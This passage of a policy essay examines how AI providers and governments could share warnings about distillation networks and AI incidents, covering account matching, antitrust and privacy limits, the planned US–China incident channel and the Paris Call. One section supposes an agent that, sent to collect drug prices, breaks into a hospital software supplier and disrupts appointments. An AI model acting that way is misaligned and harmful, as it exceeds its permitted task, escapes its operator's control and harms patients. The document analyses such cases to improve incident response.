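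| Account patterns | Hundreds of accounts that keep the same schedule | What kind of work a group of customers does, and how much | Which signs the provider measures, and roughly where it draws the line |
| Methods | A prompt that makes a model reveal its reasoning | Nothing, if the sender writes a fresh example | A weakness that others can use until the provider fixes it |
| Names | A reseller, a laboratory or an employee | Exactly whom the provider suspects | Little, unless the sender includes its evidence |

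A shared payment card is a good clue that accounts at two companies are linked, but a company can't simply send card numbers to a competitor. It could instead send a hash, a code calculated from the number, and the competitor could look for the same code among its own customers. A plain hash gives poor protection because anyone who knows the bank's six-digit prefix has only about a billion card numbers to try, which a computer can do in minutes. It would be safer for a neutral body to do the matching with a secret key that neither company holds.

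### A banned network moves to another provider

Suppose a reseller runs 3,000 accounts at provider A and sells access through them to several laboratories. Provider A bans all of them on Monday. By Wednesday the reseller has opened the same number at provider B, which has 10 million honest customers. Each new account looks to B like it belongs to a small software developer.

A sends B the network addresses the reseller used, the date of the ban and a short description of the traffic: a fixed template, constantly changing tasks and steady use day and night. A doesn't need to mention which classifier flagged the traffic.

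B finds the addresses in 2,400 of the reseller's accounts and 10,000 honest ones, because the reseller sends its requests through commercial VPNs and home connections that other people also use. Fewer than one in five of the matching accounts belong to the reseller, so banning them all would mostly affect innocent customers. B then keeps only the accounts opened since Monday, which leaves the reseller's 2,400 and, say, 100 honest ones. The reseller now holds 96 per cent of the remaining accounts. B's investigators compare those accounts with A's description before closing any.

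The date filter will miss any stolen API keys the reseller uses, because those belong to older accounts. B has to look for them separately.

The message also needs to go out quickly. If A's lawyers take a week to approve it, and the reseller runs 640,000 exchanges a day, as Alibaba's operators did on average in the spring, the laboratories collect about 4.5 million more exchanges. The reseller may also have changed its addresses by then.

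B should tell A which addresses turned out to belong mainly to honest customers, so that A can remove them from its list. B may also have learned something A couldn't see, such as which laboratory was buying the answers.

### What operates now

The Frontier Model Forum has the most developed arrangement among competitors. In March 2025, it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not a member, so a network that moved its misuse from Claude to Grok would have moved to a company outside the agreement. Outsiders can't tell from the agreement how much information the members share or how quickly.

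The Frontier Model Forum tries to stay out of politics. In remarks about the hacking abilities of advanced models, a speaker for the Forum cited keeping channels open as a reason not to lobby for specific policies. That seems wise, because members that disagree about sanctions or chip exports can still warn each other about a reseller.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Several industries already have such centres. Members send in warnings, and the centre's analysts can remove identifying details before passing the warnings on. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) forwarded the September advisory to water utilities within two days, although few utilities have models that others would want to distill.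 Under the plan, the AI centre would serve critical infrastructure, so it might be more useful to a hospital with a faulty chatbot than to two model developers dealing with the same dishonest customer.

The centre's current status is unclear, so it is safest to treat it as a proposal until it has members and has passed on a warning. Most of the sharing that has been shown to work is private, such as Anthropic's warnings to other companies about GTG-1002 and the dating studio. Companies that don't get these warnings have to rely on public advisories.

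### Four obstacles between companies

American competition law restricts agreements among rivals, including agreements to refuse a customer. If companies A and B jointly decided never to serve a certain reseller, the reseller could call it a boycott. Companies usually avoid this problem by exchanging facts and deciding separately how to act on them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the agencies could issue a similar statement about distillation.

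The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts sharing threat indicators from antitrust law. But its definition of a threat leaves out conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so a reseller with stolen cards or keys fits the definition better than a researcher who pays legitimately for access and then trains a model on the answers. Congress also let the law lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so it is a poor basis for a permanent system. NSTM-4, a White House memorandum, encourages sharing but can't create an antitrust exemption.

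Privacy law also limits what companies can share. European law treats a network address linked to a person as personal data. It accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, provided that a company uses no more than it needs. Companies can therefore share addresses without conversations and delete them after a few weeks. Sample prompts are also risky to share. Real people wrote the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, so passing on a sample would expose customers who had done nothing wrong. An example written from scratch would show the method just as well.

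A company may also stay silent for fear of a lawsuit. If A wrongly links a start-up to a proxy network and B closes its account, the start-up could lose its product overnight and sue both. The 2015 act protects companies from liability when they share indicators under its rules. But a sender with full immunity has less incentive to check its facts. A duty to correct mistakes, and a right for the start-up to appeal to someone other than the company that banned it, would restore some of that incentive.

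Commercial interest is probably the hardest obstacle, because no legal exemption can make a company want to share. When a distiller moves to a competitor, as Zhipu did in part, the provider it left may benefit, and the competitor earns money from the new customer. A warning can also reveal an embarrassing weakness in the sender's defences.

One remedy is to send fewer warnings to members that send none. This could encourage companies to send worthless warnings, so the group would have to count only those that helped someone. A neutral centre could also hide which member had been attacked. Resellers move back and forth between providers, so a company that helps a competitor this month may need the same help next month.

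### The US–China incident channel

U.S. and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue shortly before the presidents' summit in Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a further exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China confirmed both the next day, using "AI" instead of "SI".

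The announcement set no date for the channel to open. It also did not define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

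The US and China were still developing a direct alert channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

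Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump favoured safeguards on "at least a minimal basis". When asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

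Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was running or that the separate exchange due that month had taken place. The presidents' next meeting is planned for mid-December in Miami.

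The planned US-China channel for AI incidents has political support but no known procedure. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and probably appoint technical staff. The United States has no binding federal rule that requires such reports.

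Unofficial talks have done some of the preparation. At a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants worked through scenarios and compared what they meant by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Officials could use those scenarios for a first exercise.

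### The Paris declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online on 9 November. The resulting declaration, the Paris Call, commits its signatories to strengthen early warning and notification of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

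The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did executives of companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on Sabah's list of signatories. China and Australia are on neither that list nor ABC Color's list of participants.

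Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister stressed that countries might monitor models in different ways, and Britain wants to raise the subject at the G20 in 2027. For now the declaration is a promise of future work, and it is open to further signatures.

It does have an advantage over the US–China plan because companies signed it themselves, including OpenAI and Hugging Face. In July, those two companies took four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure to connect their evidence. A working alert system could have prompted them to compare it on the first day, without requiring governments to agree on who was to blame.

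### An escaped agent that harms both countries

Suppose an American developer asks an agent to collect data on drug prices. The agent breaks into a company that supplies scheduling software to hospitals, and appointments disappear in Chicago and Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American network addresses.

A government that sees an AI incident can't tell from the incident alone whether it is an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either the US or China would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

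A useful first message from Washington would list the agent's addresses, the accounts it used and the systems it had reached, and give a time by which the developer would shut it down. If the traffic then stopped on schedule, Chinese responders would know that the Americans controlled the agent, but a government running a deliberate attack could do the same. The damage in Chicago would be better evidence of an accident. So would a warning about an affected system that China had not yet discovered, since a spy would normally keep quiet about it.

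With this exchange, China can restore its hospitals sooner and the United States lowers the risk of retaliation. China has to reveal a weakness in its hospitals, and the United States has to admit that one of its companies lost control of an agent, but these disclosures do less harm than a mistaken counterattack would.

The threshold for using the line would decide whether it is used in time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely trigger. Triolo's threshold is better for government systems and critical infrastructure, because suspicion begins when someone finds the intruder, often before anyone knows how much damage it has done. An event like the Medicare break-in would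 meet his threshold but probably not Chan's.

Even a good threshold can't help if the developer doesn't disclose the incident. If disclosure took as long as the 83 days in the Medicare case, China might learn the truth only after it had responded.

### A theft that one state blames on the other's companies

Now suppose Washington uses the same line to report that a Chinese laboratory is distilling an American model through thousands of fake accounts, and asks Beijing to stop it.

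The Chinese government has less reason to help. China benefits from the laboratory's better model, and its commerce ministry regards distillation as a neutral technique. If the American agencies are right that the Chinese government already knew, it would learn nothing new from the message. To make a convincing case, the American government would have to show how it linked the accounts to the laboratory. Chinese officials could pass this on to the laboratory, which would change its methods. If the American government withholds the evidence, the Chinese government can call the accusation groundless.

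It is unclear from the announcements whether the channel covers such cases. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include the theft of a model and who would be at each end of the line.

Beijing again has a reason to deny the theft of model weights if the suspect works for a Chinese company or for the state, even though breaking into a company's servers is a crime in both countries. If a criminal gang instead steals the weights of a model that can help design a virus and offers them for sale, neither government is accused and both are in danger, so both would want to know how to identify the file and where the gang is selling it.

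### One channel or two

A separate line for emergencies would keep accusations of theft from blocking a warning about an agent. The two subjects also need different people, since technical staff may have minutes to stop an agent, while lawyers and trade officials can spend months on the evidence for a theft. The governments already accept this logic in part. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications as well as to create the AI channel.

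One argument against separate lines for reporting model theft and emergencies is that responders often don't know at first which they are dealing with. An AI agent in a hospital's network, for example, might be running on a stolen copy of a model, in which case the theft and the emergency are the same event. Officials lose time if they must first decide which line to call.

Formally separating a channel from other disputes may not protect it either. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks and suspended talks on climate change, which had nothing to do with Taiwan. A government could similarly protest chip controls by refusing to answer the AI line, even if the line officially has nothing to do with chips. A line reserved for rare emergencies may also fail because staff change jobs and nobody notices that a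 number no longer works.

Two channels seem better than one, provided that people can report any harm in progress on the emergency line without having to say who caused it. Disputes about distillation would go to trade or law-enforcement officials. If a stolen model started damaging hospitals, responders would report the damage on the emergency line at once and leave the theft to those officials. Monthly test messages and occasional small exercises would show whether anyone still answers.
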